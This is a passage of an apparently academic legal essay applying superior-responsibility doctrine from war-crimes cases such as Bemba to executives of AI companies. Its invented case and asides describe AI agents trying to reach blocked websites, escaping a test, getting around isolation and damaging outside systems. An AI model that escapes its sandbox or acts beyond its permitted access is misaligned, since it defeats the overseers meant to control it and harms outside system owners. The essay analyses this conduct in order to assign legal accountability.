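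A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's tests and known problems. An executive who approved one would find it hard to deny knowing about the problems in it. But developers normally publish system cards at release, so they are of little use in a case about damage during training, unless they describe an earlier model that behaved the same way. Risk reports, in which a company assesses the dangers of its models more broadly, are often better evidence against senior people because leadership is part of their audience. The presumption from the Hostages case, that a general knows of reports received at his headquarters, would fit a risk report addressed to the chief executive.

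Incident logs are harder to assess. Suppose a log on a shared server records thirty attempts by agents to reach blocked websites, and the chief executive could have opened it at any time. The Čelebići judges said that information need only be "available", but they can hardly have meant every file that a superior has permission to open. A court would probably look for evidence that someone had drawn the executive's attention to the log. Under a negligence standard, the log would be much more damaging, because the prosecutor could ask why no senior executive had arranged to be told about repeated attempts. Automated monitoring makes the problem worse, because software can flag more events than any person can read.

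A prosecutor's most useful evidence is usually a warning in which an employee named the model and described the danger directly to the executive. Some statutes now protect employees who give such warnings. A message that the company is moving too fast is less useful, because it expresses a concern that many employees may have about all of the company's work and does not identify a specific problem for the executive to look into.

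### Public warnings about AI

Executives of AI companies often say in public that their technology is dangerous. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". If an accident happens later, critics may cite such statements to argue that the executive can't claim to have been surprised.

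The Bagilishema appeal is the closest authority, and it supports the opposite conclusion. According to the IRMCT collection, the judges distinguished information about the general situation in Rwanda from information that put the mayor on notice that his own subordinates might commit crimes. Everyone in Rwanda in 1994 knew about the massacres. A warning about the whole industry is likewise general information, and it does not show that its author knew a particular team had left a particular model online.

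Such warnings can still help to prove at trial what an executive understood. Courts judge a superior's understanding in light of that superior's own position, and an executive who has written about the dangers of models that can hack could not plausibly claim to have thought a failed cyber test unimportant. Under a negligence standard, the warnings would also support requiring more diligence, since someone who thinks the work could be catastrophic has more reason to check on it than someone who sincerely thinks it harmless.

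Using executives' public warnings as evidence against them risks punishing candour, because an executive who never mentions danger leaves prosecutors with less to quote. Courts could reduce this risk by treating such warnings only as evidence of expertise, which prosecutors could also prove from an executive's training and the company's internal policies. But a public statement that describes a specific failure in the company's own systems is evidence of more than expertise. For example, an executive who publishes an account of how the company's agents escaped from a test has shown that they knew about the escape and the risk of another.

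### The four standards applied to the invented case

The table assumes a domestic law under which the research lead committed an offence by training the model with internet access above the cyber-risk limit. The superior must therefore know, or have the required degree of warning, that she was doing so. The vice president's weekly summaries included the test result, but nothing in the case indicates that they included the internet connection.

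| Standard | Vice president | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Liable only if prosecutors prove that the vice president knew both about the result and about the open connection | Not liable, unless someone passed on the information by another route |
| Conscious disregard | Uncertain. The summaries clearly showed that the model exceeded the limit, but perhaps not that it was still online | Not liable, because there was no information to disregard |
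| Had reason to know | Probably meets the standard, even if the summaries went unread, because the result called for a question about the connection | Probably not, unless there were other warnings, such as an earlier breach that went unpunished |
| Should have known | Meets the standard | Uncertain. It depends on whether a diligent chief executive would have arranged to hear about breaches of the limit |

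Whether the vice president meets the standard of conscious disregard depends on facts that a trial would have to establish. If runs of this kind normally had internet access and the vice president knew it, the summary was clear enough. If staff normally disconnected a model once it exceeded the limit, the vice president could say that the result had seemed under control. An unanswered question in the vice president's handwriting next to the result would weaken the defence.

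For the chief executive, the dashboard's timing matters more than its contents. The model caused the damage on day 20, and a monthly dashboard might not have arrived by then even if it had included the result. A prosecutor using the negligence standard should therefore argue that the chief executive ought to have required an immediate report of any breach of the cyber-risk limit. The company's own policy would support that argument, because it treated a breach as serious enough to forbid internet access. The defence could reply that the chief executive had reasonably left enforcement to the vice president, who did get the reports. Such delegation is normal in a large company, but the reply is weaker because the chief executive never checked that the arrangement worked.

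## What a superior must do to prevent, stop and report

The last element of superior responsibility is the failure to act. Under the Rome Statute, a superior must take measures to prevent crimes, repress them and submit them to the competent authorities.

### Why later punishment is not enough

Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* explains that the duties apply at different times. Prevention applies before crimes happen and can include training troops and ordering them not to commit crimes. Repression means stopping crimes that have already begun, for example by disciplining the soldiers responsible or moving them somewhere they can do no more harm. Submission means making sure that someone investigates the crimes and prosecutes those who committed them. One measure can serve several duties. For example, a court-martial for looting punishes the soldier responsible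 and may deter further looting.

A failure in any of these duties can be enough for liability. If a commander knew that a crime was coming and let it happen, punishing the soldier afterwards does not clear him, although a court may take it into account at sentencing. Without this rule, a commander who wanted a village burned could let his men burn it and avoid liability by court-martialing one of them. An executive could likewise let a dangerous training run finish, keep the model and avoid liability by dismissing the researcher. If a commander learned of the crime only afterwards, he can still meet his duty by punishing or reporting it.

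The tribunals ask whether superiors took steps to secure an adequate investigation that could lead to a prosecution. Superiors do not have to conduct the investigation or the trial themselves, but if they refer the matter to an authority, that authority must be competent and functioning.

Judges and campaigners disagree about whether a superior who can punish must also report. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case described reporting as a remedy for commanders who cannot punish their own forces. Amnesty International objects that armies often charge soldiers suspected of horrific violence with minor offences such as disobeying orders, so internal discipline should not replace a criminal trial. The disagreement hardly affects companies, because an executive can dismiss an employee but cannot prosecute one. On either view, the executive should report an employee's serious crime to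 the authorities. It is much less clear what an executive should report when an AI agent causes damage and no employee has committed a crime. A domestic law would have to specify which events executives must report and to which authority.

### General and specific duties

Some measures make sense before anyone suspects wrongdoing, such as training troops or setting up a reporting system. Others respond to a known danger, such as an order to keep a violent unit out of a town. The trial and appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović disagreed about whether this difference matters in law.

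The trial judges distinguished a commander's general duties from the duty to act on a specific danger. In their view, neglecting the general duties was not enough by itself to make a commander guilty, though a court could consider it along with the other facts. A commander who had trained his troops well also could not rely on that training if he then ignored a specific danger. The appeal judges called the distinction a "confusing and unhelpful dichotomy" and held that looking for the breach of a specific duty added a requirement that the law did not contain.

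Even under the appeal judges' approach, poor training is not a crime in itself. But the two approaches can lead to different results when a superior learns of a danger very late. Suppose a commander who never trained his troops learns that they are about to loot a town. He immediately forbids it, but they ignore him. Under the trial judges' approach, he has a good defence because he did what the specific danger required. The appeal judges' approach makes it easier to count the missing training against him.

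Kvirikashvili's *The Duties under the Doctrine of Superior Responsibility* compares the doctrine with corporate compliance practice and concludes that the distinction between general measures and responses to a known danger is worth keeping. In one example, a company has no procedure for internal investigations, but an officer who hears of a bribery plan investigates it quickly and properly, so the missing procedure does no harm. In another, an audit finds that fraud happened partly because staff did not understand the rules. The officer punishes the offenders but trains nobody, and months later there is more fraud in other branches. Training is normally a general measure, but here the audit had identified it as the remedy for a known danger.

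The audit example shows how a general duty can become a specific one. Running an annual security course is ordinary good management for an AI company. But if an incident review finds that engineers left a model online because they misunderstood the policy, teaching them the policy becomes an urgent preventive measure, and an executive who has read the review can't treat it as routine.

### Bemba's troops and his conviction

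In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba sent troops from Congo to help Ange-Félix Patassé, the president of the Central African Republic, fight a rebellion led by General François Bozizé. Bemba had founded the MLC, a political party based in north-western Congo, and commanded its military branch. His troops were there from about 26 October 2002 to 15 March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians.

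The *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), in which the International Criminal Court (ICC) acquitted Bemba, describes how he responded to the reports of crimes. In the first days of the campaign he set up an inquiry under Colonel Mondonga, which led to a court-martial in December for looting. Around 2 November he travelled to the Central African Republic and met Patassé and the United Nations representative, General Cissé. He gave a speech to his troops later that month. At the end of December a commission spent four days questioning witnesses about looting in the town of Zongo.

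In January 2003 Bemba wrote to Cissé about the allegations. In February he wrote to FIDH, a human rights federation that had just published a report on the crimes. The federation's president replied that he had serious reservations about the impartiality of the MLC's trials. He also said FIDH had taken the matter to the ICC and encouraged Bemba to send the court what he knew. At the end of February Bemba sent a fact-finding mission to the town of Sibut.

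Belgian authorities arrested Bemba in May 2008, according to the ICC's *Summary of Trial Chamber III's Judgment of 21 March 2016* (2016). The trial judges convicted him in March 2016 of murder and rape as crimes against humanity, and of murder, rape and pillaging as war crimes. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that Bemba, although a party leader, had effectively acted as a military commander. They therefore applied Article 28(a) rather than the provision for civilian superiors.

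The trial judges thought Bemba's measures had achieved very little. The Mondonga inquiry had not questioned suspects about murder or followed up reports of rape, and only seven soldiers had stood trial, all for taking minor items and small sums of money. The Zongo commission consisted entirely of MLC officials. In Sibut, armed MLC soldiers had moved among the people the mission was interviewing. The judges concluded that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They listed other things he could have done, including training his men properly, ordering a genuine investigation, dismissing officers and moving troops away from civilians. They also noted that he had considered withdrawing his troops in November but did so only in March, for political reasons.

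### Why the appeal judges acquitted him

On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the incidents behind the conviction fell outside the charges, because prosecutors had added them too late. That left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. For these crimes, the majority found that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that Bemba had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

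One error was to judge Bemba with hindsight. The majority said that a court cannot show that a commander acted unreasonably just by listing the crimes and the measures he might have taken. It must identify concrete measures that were available to him at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. The accused must also know before trial which omissions the prosecution relies on. Prosecutors had never told Bemba that they would fault him for not moving troops away from civilians, and he said he would have argued that moving them risked deaths from friendly fire.

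This was an improvement on Yamashita's trial, where the officers who tried him never said which inspection or order would have met his duty. Amnesty International criticises much of the appeal judgment but agrees with the majority on this point, and thinks the majority should have given it more weight. A statute for executives could likewise require prosecutors to say which order an executive should have given and by when.

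The majority also thought that the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country to investigate crimes. Bemba's men depended partly on the local authorities for access to places and witnesses. The trial judges had found that he made no effort to refer the allegations to those authorities, but they had not addressed his claim that he had written to the country's prime minister asking for an international inquiry. The prosecution had not disputed the letter.

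The majority held that a commander must act in good faith, but that a measure does not become less reasonable because he takes it partly to protect his troops' reputation. This seems right, and it would apply equally to a company that suspends a risky training run because it fears bad publicity. Miles Jackson, an Oxford law professor, argued in a 2019 debate on the ICC Forum website that an adequate measure remains adequate whatever the reason for it, but that evidence of a bad motive may help to prove that an inquiry was a sham.

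The majority added that commanders may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of different measures and choose the least disruptive one, as long as they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. It also said that a commander is not automatically to blame for the shortcomings of an independent inquiry. A court must ask whether the shortcomings were serious, whether the commander knew about them, and whether he had the practical ability and authority to correct them.

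### The dissent and the critics

Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański would have upheld the conviction. The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) reports that they thought the majority had accepted Bemba's account of his difficulties uncritically. He had not named any investigation that he had attempted and found impossible. In their view, the majority had also asked the wrong question about the inquiries. The court should have taken the inquiries into account in deciding whether Bemba had done everything necessary and reasonable, which it could do without finding him responsible for each flaw in them.

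The dissent is most convincing on rape. Most of the crimes that remained in the case were rapes, but the December court-martial and the Zongo commission had dealt only with looting. The majority objected that the trial judges had not found that Bemba deliberately limited the inquiries. But a commander who has heard reports of rape and receives a file about stolen goods can see that something is missing, even if he didn't plan it. The majority also pointed out that most of the proven crimes happened early in the campaign. That helps Bemba on the early crimes, but not on a rape in the town of Mongoumba on 5 March 2003, more than four months after the troops arrived.

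Much of the disagreement was about the role of appeal judges. The majority held that appeal judges must overturn a factual finding if they can reasonably doubt it. The dissenters applied the traditional test, which asks whether a reasonable trial court could have reached the finding. They also complained that the majority had expressed doubts about Bemba's knowledge and control without resolving them. The acquittal is weak evidence that his measures were good enough, because the majority formally concluded that the trial judges had not properly established his failure. Sadat (2019) writes in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* that the judges' separate opinions created considerable confusion about the court's law.

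Amann's *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down* argues that the majority set the standard far too low. She says its remarks on distance do much to excuse commanders who stay away from the field. She also points out that the majority cited no authority for letting commanders weigh costs and benefits, an idea from economics that she considers ill-suited to protecting civilians.

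She objects to the passage on costs partly because it is ambiguous. If the majority meant that a commander may choose the least burdensome of several measures that would work, the rule is sensible. It would be alarming if he could also reject an effective measure because it would delay his campaign, and choose one that probably won't work. The condition that he must reasonably expect the measure to succeed supports the first reading. Applied to a company, that reading would let an executive disconnect a model instead of cancelling the project, but not leave the model connected because a competitor was about to release a rival product.

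Jackson disagrees with those who think the court created a special rule for remote commanders. Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the three judges in the majority, expressly rejected such a rule in his separate opinion, and the dissenters treated distance as just one of the facts. Jackson adds that distance can make some measures easier. A commander far from the front may struggle to secure evidence but be better placed to find money and political support for an inquiry. An executive can usually consult logs or cut off a computer's network access from anywhere, so working in another city would be a poor excuse for failing to do so.

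Michael Newton, an American law professor who represented Bemba at the appeal hearing, defends the acquittal. The trial judges had used the reports Bemba received from his troops as evidence that he controlled them. Newton argues that this would encourage commanders to cut off communication with forces they lend to someone else. The concern is legitimate, and it resembles the problem of executives who arrange not to be told. It is weaker as a defence of the acquittal, because a court can expect a commander to act on reports without penalising him for asking for them.

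The other two judges in the majority, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, wrote in a separate opinion that senior commanders are in principle entitled to rely on lower-level commanders to keep troops in check. Chief executives would no doubt want to use the same argument. German courts have considered how far managers may delegate under company law, which offers some guidance although it is not criminal law. According to Pohlmann & Company's *Nuremberg Higher Regional Court Confirms Compliance Obligation of Managing Directors*, a managing director who delegates compliance must still "supervise the supervisors", though random checks are generally enough to monitor staff. The law firm Freshfields describes another German ruling that requires the board member responsible for compliance to regularly obtain the results of internal investigations and find out what the company did about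 any violations. Under such a rule, a chief executive could leave the weekly summaries to a vice president, but would have to check from time to time that the vice president acted on them.

### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

Article 28 covers crimes that subordinates commit "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. On a strict reading, prosecutors would have to prove but-for causation, meaning that the crime would not have happened if the superior had exercised proper control. This is difficult to prove for an omission, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the superior had acted.

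The pre-trial judges in Bemba's case adopted an easier test in 2009. Amnesty International reports that they considered it enough for the commander's omission to have increased the risk of the crimes. Suppose an order to stop would have worked nine times out of ten. A superior who did not give it clearly increased the risk, but a court could still have a reasonable doubt about whether the order would have prevented this particular crime. His omission would meet the risk test but might well fail the but-for test. But almost any neglect, even cancelling one training session, increases some risk slightly, so a legislature that adopted the risk test for executives should probably require a substantial increase.

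Neither test works for a failure to punish, because a failure that comes after a crime cannot have caused it or made it more likely. Amnesty International therefore argued in the Bemba case that Article 28 should contain no causation requirement. The pre-trial judges kept the requirement but applied it only to the duty to prevent. Both solutions preserve the duty to punish but fit the text awkwardly, because the words "as a result of" come before the list of duties and seem to apply to all of them.

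Another answer is that soldiers who go unpunished are more likely to commit further crimes. This connects the failure to punish with later crimes but not with the first one, so it does not apply if there was only one crime.

A better but incomplete answer is that the crime has to result from a failure to exercise control properly, which Article 28 mentions separately from the failure to prevent, repress or report. Suppose a commander neglects discipline for months, a soldier commits a murder as a result, and the commander covers it up. The neglect caused the murder and the cover-up breached the duty to report, so both conditions are met. If he had instead run a disciplined unit and covered up a single unexpected murder, he would not be liable under Article 28, although he might be guilty of another offence.

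The court has not made its own position on causation clear. According to Lawdragon's *ICC finds Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo guilty* (2016), the trial judges found that the crimes resulted from Bemba's failure to exercise control properly, and they mentioned that he had done nothing about his troops' poor training. Amnesty International understands them to have accepted the risk test without expressly limiting causation to prevention. In *Separate Opinion of Steiner* (2016), the presiding trial judge noted that Article 86(1) of Additional Protocol I uses similar words about breaches that "result from" a failure to act, and thought its plain meaning supported a causal link. Before the appeal hearing, the appeal judges asked the parties whether the law required but-for causation, high probability, reasonable foreseeability or something else. The judges disagreed among themselves and left the question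 open.

A domestic legislature could avoid the problem by making failure to report a separate offence. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the executive knew about a specified event and did not report it in time, and the cause of the event would not matter.

### What the measures would look like in a company

The trial judgment in Bemba's case, the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2016), lists general preventive measures and specific ones, both drawn mostly from earlier tribunals. The appeal judges' complaint about hindsight concerned a third list, of measures Bemba himself could have taken. The table's last row comes from that third list because it is the one that mentions sharing information with the authorities.

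| Measure in the Bemba trial judgment | Counterpart in an AI company | Where the counterpart is weak |
|---|---|---|
| General: train forces in the laws of war | Train staff in the company's safety limits and in when to stop a run | The company writes its own limits and can loosen them |
| General: secure reports that operations followed the law | Require reports of test results and of breaches of policy | The people who write the reports may be those who broke the policy |
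| General: issue orders that bring practices into line with the law | Forbid internet access for models above a set level of hacking ability | Breaking a company policy is usually not a crime |
| Specific: insist that a higher authority act immediately | Take the danger to the chief executive or the board | A complaint prevents nothing if they ignore it |
| Specific: postpone a military operation | Suspend a project or postpone a release | Postponing a release does not prevent damage during training |
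| Specific: suspend, exclude or redeploy violent subordinates | Remove a manager and cancel their system access | The model stays dangerous after the manager has gone |
| Specific: conduct operations in a way that removes opportunities for crime | Train and test the model without an internet connection | An agent may find a way around the isolation |
| From the list of what Bemba could have done: share information with the authorities | Notify the police, a regulator and anyone whose systems the model damaged | It may be unclear which authority is responsible |

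The row on removing subordinates shows the largest difference between an army and an AI company. Sending a violent soldier home removes the danger he poses, but when an executive removes a reckless manager, the training run continues unless someone stops it. An executive should therefore usually deal with the model first and can leave discipline for a day or two. Suspending a run is expensive but clearly feasible, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

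Training is a weak remedy when an employee already knows the rule. The research lead in the invented case carried on even though the written policy plainly forbade it, and more training would probably not have changed her mind. Closing the connection would have stopped her whether or not she agreed.

### What the vice president had to do, and when

If the weekly summaries in the invented case reached the vice president on days 7 and 14, a court would first have to decide when the duty to act began, because the appeal judges in Bemba's case insisted on assessing measures against what the superior knew, or should have known, at the time. Under the "had reason to know" standard, the duty began on day 7, when the test result gave the vice president reason to ask about the internet connection. The research lead or the infrastructure manager could have answered within hours.

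Once the vice president had the answer, the next step was to order the connection closed. Day 8 is a fair deadline because company policy already required the model to be offline and disconnecting it takes little time. If the law required conscious disregard, prosecutors might have to accept a later deadline.

The vice president could have met the duty to prevent by ordering staff to disconnect the model and getting confirmation from the infrastructure manager that it was offline. The vice president did not have to cancel the project or dismiss anyone, because disconnecting the model was less disruptive and could reasonably be expected to work. A reminder to all staff about the policy or a review due on day 30 would not have been enough.

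If the vice president had given the order and the research lead had falsely replied that the model was offline, the case would be harder to decide. The Bemba majority would not automatically blame a superior for a subordinate's poor execution. But the research lead had already ignored the policy once, so a careful vice president would have asked someone else to confirm. If the vice president had asked the infrastructure manager, who also lied, the vice president would have a good defence.

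The summary on day 14 gave the vice president another chance to act. An order that day would still have come six days before the damage, and the failure on day 7 would then have done no harm unless the model had already done something outside the company. A vice president who still did nothing could not plausibly claim to have only missed one line in a busy week.

Causation would be fairly easy to prove against the vice president. If the logs show that the model did the damage over the open connection, closing it on day 8 would almost certainly have prevented the damage, which would satisfy even the but-for test. It would be much harder to prove that the damage resulted from a general failure to train staff.

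The duties to stop and report began on day 20. The company had to shut the model down, preserve the logs and warn the owners of the damaged systems. If the research lead had committed an offence, or if a statute covered the damage itself, someone also had to inform the authorities. Dismissing her on day 21 might be justified, but it would not excuse the vice president for the previous two weeks.

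The chief executive also had to act once the news arrived, even if the incomplete dashboard was a good defence until then. Suppose the chief executive stopped the model but kept the incident secret to protect the company's reputation. The secrecy did not cause the damage on day 20, so the chief executive might escape liability for the cover-up if the domestic rule copied the words "as a result of" and a court applied them to every duty. A separate offence of failing to report would still apply.

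## Whether it is fair to blame superiors for what subordinates do

The vice president who did nothing about two weekly summaries could be guilty of the damage to the outside computers, or only of supervising the research lead badly. The choice affects fairness as well as stigma, because a court should have to find more fault before convicting someone of a more serious crime.

### A share in the crime or a separate offence

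In the Hadžihasanović case, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal began to disagree openly about blaming commanders for their subordinates' crimes. The majority held in 2003 that a commander is not liable for crimes his troops committed before he took over. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of the dissenters, wanted to hold such a commander responsible for leaving the earlier crimes unpunished. Nobody can take part in a crime that ended before he arrived, so, as Robinson recounts, Shahabuddeen read the statute as making the commander guilty of failing to supervise his troops, not of taking part in their crimes. Several trial chambers then adopted this reading.

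The shift that Meloni found in the judges' reasoning had little effect on their verdicts. In 2003 the appeal judges in the case of the prison warden Milorad Krnojelac wrote that prosecutors do not charge a superior with his subordinates' crimes. Yet prosecutors had charged Krnojelac with murder and torture, and the same judges found him guilty of both as a superior. Robinson uses this example to argue that the tribunals kept treating superiors as parties to the crimes, despite what they wrote. He notes that appeal judges later rejected outright the view that command responsibility is a separate offence.

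The main exception was Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian Muslim forces around Srebrenica when military police killed and mistreated Serb prisoners there in the winter of 1992–93. In June 2006 trial judges convicted him of what an ICTY summary calls "failing to discharge his duty as a superior" and sentenced him to two years. He was released immediately because he had already spent more than three years in detention. *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2007) notes that many people in the former Yugoslavia criticised the sentence. Prosecutors called it too mild, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. On appeal, the prosecutors also argued that the trial judges had wrongly treated superior responsibility as a separate offence rather than a form of liability.

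The appeal judges acquitted Orić in July 2008 without deciding that point. SENSE reported that prosecutors had identified only one culprit under Orić's command, Atif Krdžić, and that the trial judges had not made clear what he was criminally responsible for. So a conviction worded as a failure of duty still depended on a subordinate's guilt.

The judges who sentenced Orić to two years gave "pivotal consideration" to conditions in Srebrenica, according to the ICTY press release *Naser Oric Convicted* (2006), so his sentence is a poor guide to the usual punishment for dereliction. Stronger Serb forces had surrounded the town, and it could not cope with the refugees arriving there. Enver Hadžihasanović received five years in 2006 for failing to prevent or punish murder and cruel treatment, and the appeal judges reduced this to three and a half years in 2008. Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of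 the Rwandan radio station, received 30 years on appeal, although only his convictions as a superior had survived. These sentences vary so widely that the seriousness of the crimes and the superior's circumstances seem to have mattered more at sentencing than the legal label.

Under section 4 of Germany's *Code of Crimes against International Law* (2002), a superior who fails to prevent a subordinate's crime receives the same punishment as the person who committed it. German courts can ordinarily reduce a sentence when the offender merely failed to act, but section 4 rules this out. It covers only superiors who intentionally let the crime happen, because German criminal law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so.

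A separate offence, originally section 13 and now section 14, covers superiors who intentionally or negligently fail to supervise a subordinate properly. It applies only if the subordinate then commits a crime that the superior could have foreseen and prevented. The maximum sentence is five years for an intentional failure and three for a negligent one. Civilians can commit either offence, and CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, an entry in a database of national laws, shows that the code counts anyone who effectively runs a business as a civilian superior. But the subordinate's crime must still be an international crime.

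Under this scheme, a general who knows that a massacre is coming and lets it happen can go to prison for life, like the killers, while a general who carelessly failed to check on the unit faces three years at most. Robinson, who helped draft Canada's separate offence, recommends the German law as a model for other legislatures. A version for AI companies could punish a vice president who knew the model was still online as severely as the research lead. A vice president who never read the summaries could be convicted of a lesser offence. The chief executive in the invented case, who had no information about the test, could be guilty only of the lesser offence.

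### Negligence and crimes of intent

The objection to treating a negligent superior as a party to his subordinates' crime is clearest for genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. Under a "should have known" standard, a court could convict a commander as a party to genocide even if he neither had that intent nor knew that his troops did.

Robinson quotes the leading critics. Mirjan Damaška thought it inappropriate to associate a superior with "murderers, torturers, or rapists" because he had negligently failed to realise what his subordinates were about to do. Kai Ambos called negligent responsibility for genocide a "stunning contradiction", and thought it logically possible only if the commander is liable for his own dereliction. David Nersessian, in "Whoops, I Committed Genocide!", worried that a commander could be guilty because he got drunk at the wrong time or took an ill-advised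 holiday.

Robinson first replies that criminal negligence requires a gross departure from the care demanded by an activity that poses an obvious risk to others, such as driving, surgery or supervising factory workers. A momentary lapse by someone who is trying to do the job properly is not enough. A railway switch operator who plays cards and forgets about an approaching train is criminally negligent, and few people would accept "I just didn't think" as an excuse from him. This standard answers most of Nersessian's examples. A commander who takes a holiday has not been grossly negligent if he arranged proper supervision, though he may well have been if he left a violent unit with nobody in charge.

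Robinson then argues that the critics judge commanders as though they had committed the crimes themselves. Criminal law distinguishes principals, who carry out a crime, from accessories, who help or encourage them. In most legal systems an accessory does not need the same state of mind as the principal. The Rwanda tribunal held that someone can be an accomplice to genocide without personally intending to destroy a group. Robinson concedes that his account would fail if accessories had to be as much at fault as principals. This concession matters for a law that would apply to American companies, because some American states require an accomplice to share the principal's intent.

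But an ordinary accomplice at least knows about the crime or foresees it, so Robinson still has to explain why negligence should be enough for a commander. He points to the danger of military work. Military leaders arm people, train them to use violence and weaken their inhibitions against it, and even well-trained armies have often committed serious crimes. The law permits this activity on condition that commanders watch over it. In Robinson's view, a commander who grossly neglects that duty of vigilance has caused his own ignorance and cannot use it as a defence.

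Robinson is persuasive about how much blame a negligent commander can deserve, but less so about what the offence should be called. Two people can be equally blameworthy for different things, and the public learns from a conviction what someone did. A general who never asked what was happening in his prisons has done something terrible, but "accessory to genocide" describes it badly if he had no idea that anyone intended genocide. Robinson objects that a separate offence understates the harm the commander unleashed. A legislature could address this by naming the harm in the offence and allowing long sentences. If Robinson is right about how much blame the worst cases deserve, Germany's three-year maximum for negligence looks too low for them.

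Robinson also doubts that his argument covers most civilians. Company directors do not usually arm their staff or accustom them to violence, and he finds it plausible that only military commanders, and people who effectively act as military commanders, should be liable for negligence. Gray (2022) sees a related problem in Australia, whose criminal code had contained command responsibility for years without anyone using it. Gray argues that, outside the military, the doctrine fits poorly with domestic legal principles, including that punishment should be proportionate to culpability.

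### The moral argument for a duty on AI executives

Executives could have a moral duty of vigilance even if no court should enforce it. The argument for such a duty has four factual premises and a moral one:

1. Executives of frontier developers direct work that could seriously harm people outside the company.
2. They can stop that work.
3. They are in a better position than outsiders to see its risks.
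4. The people who might be harmed have not consented to the risk.
5. Anyone who directs dangerous work under these conditions ought to find out what the people under them are doing and stop it when it becomes too dangerous.

It follows that executives of frontier developers have this duty.

The moral premise is probably the least controversial. Robinson compares a negligent commander to a manager who fails to monitor a dam that then bursts on the people below, and few would deny that the manager had a duty to check it. The premise about control is also fairly secure for training runs and internal tests, which executives can halt, but it fails once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights.

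The company sees an unreleased model's test results before anyone else does. The research staff may understand those results better than the executives do, but that gives the executives a reason to ask them questions, since executives are entitled to answers and the public is not. The company's advantage in knowledge is smaller for models already on the market, because outside researchers can test those too and sometimes find dangers that the developer missed.

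If an AI agent damages someone's computer, the owner had no say in whether the company ran the agent. This lack of consent justifies a higher standard of care, but it doesn't show that running the agent is wrong in itself. Drivers and chemical plants also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and most societies allow both, subject to rules.

Most disagreement about the conclusion comes from disagreement about how dangerous the work is. People who see a frontier model as ordinary software will say that its makers owe the same care as any software company, while people who think a training run could end in mass deaths will find a duty of vigilance obvious. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it hard to deny that AI agents can do damage outside the company that runs them, though hacking a company is far less serious than the atrocities for which courts developed command responsibility.

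### Objections to the moral argument

AI researchers have no agreed list of forbidden acts, whereas soldiers know before a battle that they must not kill prisoners. Experts disagree about which models are safe to train or release, so an executive could be blamed for a decision that seemed reasonable at the time. Frank Murphy similarly complained that the commission that tried Yamashita could invent its standard after the event.

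The lack of a list of forbidden acts is not a serious problem for a moral duty, because people can be careless in ways that nobody has written down. Some cases are also clear without a list. The research lead in the invented case broke a limit that her own company had set, and disagreement among experts about AI in general does not make that reasonable. The objection does succeed against criminal punishment until a legislature says what is forbidden. Company policies are a poor substitute for legislation, because the executives most at risk of prosecution would be those whose companies had written the strictest policies.

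A harder objection is that armies train people for violence and AI companies don't. Much of Robinson's case for a duty of vigilance depends on that training, so it may not apply to executives who supervise researchers.

One reply is that the dam and the railway switch involve nobody trained for violence, yet both show that danger alone can create a duty to pay attention. But the switch operator is guilty of his own negligence rather than of a share in somebody else's crime. Military training is relevant to a further claim, that a superior should expect *crimes* from the people under him. An AI executive has little reason to expect researchers to commit crimes, but good reason to monitor what they are building, particularly if they are training a model to break into computers. The reply therefore supports a duty to supervise dangerous work, and perhaps a dereliction offence, but it doesn't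 justify convicting executives as parties to their employees' crimes on the basis of negligence.

Executives may also say that stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would have done the same work anyway. This is a weak excuse for harm that has already happened. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is not excused because the man next to him would have fired.

The argument about rivals is stronger as a reason for a company not to stop building powerful models. If a careful company abandons a project and a careless one takes it over, the world may be worse off. Whether that would happen is uncertain, and an executive who stands to make a fortune from continuing is not an impartial judge of it. Even if it would happen, that hardly affects the company's duty to supervise the work it has decided to do. A rival might have trained an equally capable model, but disconnecting this one from the internet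 would have prevented the damage whatever other companies did.

Finally, blaming the people at the top might excuse everyone else, or let a company scapegoat one executive. A board under public pressure could dismiss the vice president and keep the deadlines that made it tempting to ignore the test result. Engineers might also be less careful if they expected their bosses to take the blame.

Blaming one person need not reduce the blame on another, however. Under command responsibility, the subordinate who committed the crime remains fully guilty, and several superiors can be liable for the same crime. The danger of scapegoating is greatest when an organisation picks its own culprit, or when the law lets courts convict whoever holds a certain job. Requiring proof of each person's control, knowledge and failure to act reduces that danger, though companies could still quietly dismiss a scapegoat,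 as they can now.

### Whom people blame when machines do harm

Experiments can partly answer whether people treat blame as a fixed amount. For *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked a total of 1,153 participants across three studies how much they blamed an AI system, its designers and its users when the system made a harmful decision. The researchers left blame undefined to see how participants would use the word.

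The first study tested whether explaining the system's decision changed how much participants blamed those involved. Simple explanations had no effect on blame. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by referring to race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more but did not blame the machine more. In the second study, the researchers varied how harmful the decision seemed. In the third, they tried to vary how autonomous the system seemed, but this did not work, so they analysed the reasons participants had written down.

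Across the studies, blame for developers depended mostly on whether the decision seemed unfair, and blame for users more on how harmful it seemed. Blame for the machine depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all, and little on unfairness or harm. Participants who thought it made sense blamed the machine about as much as the humans.

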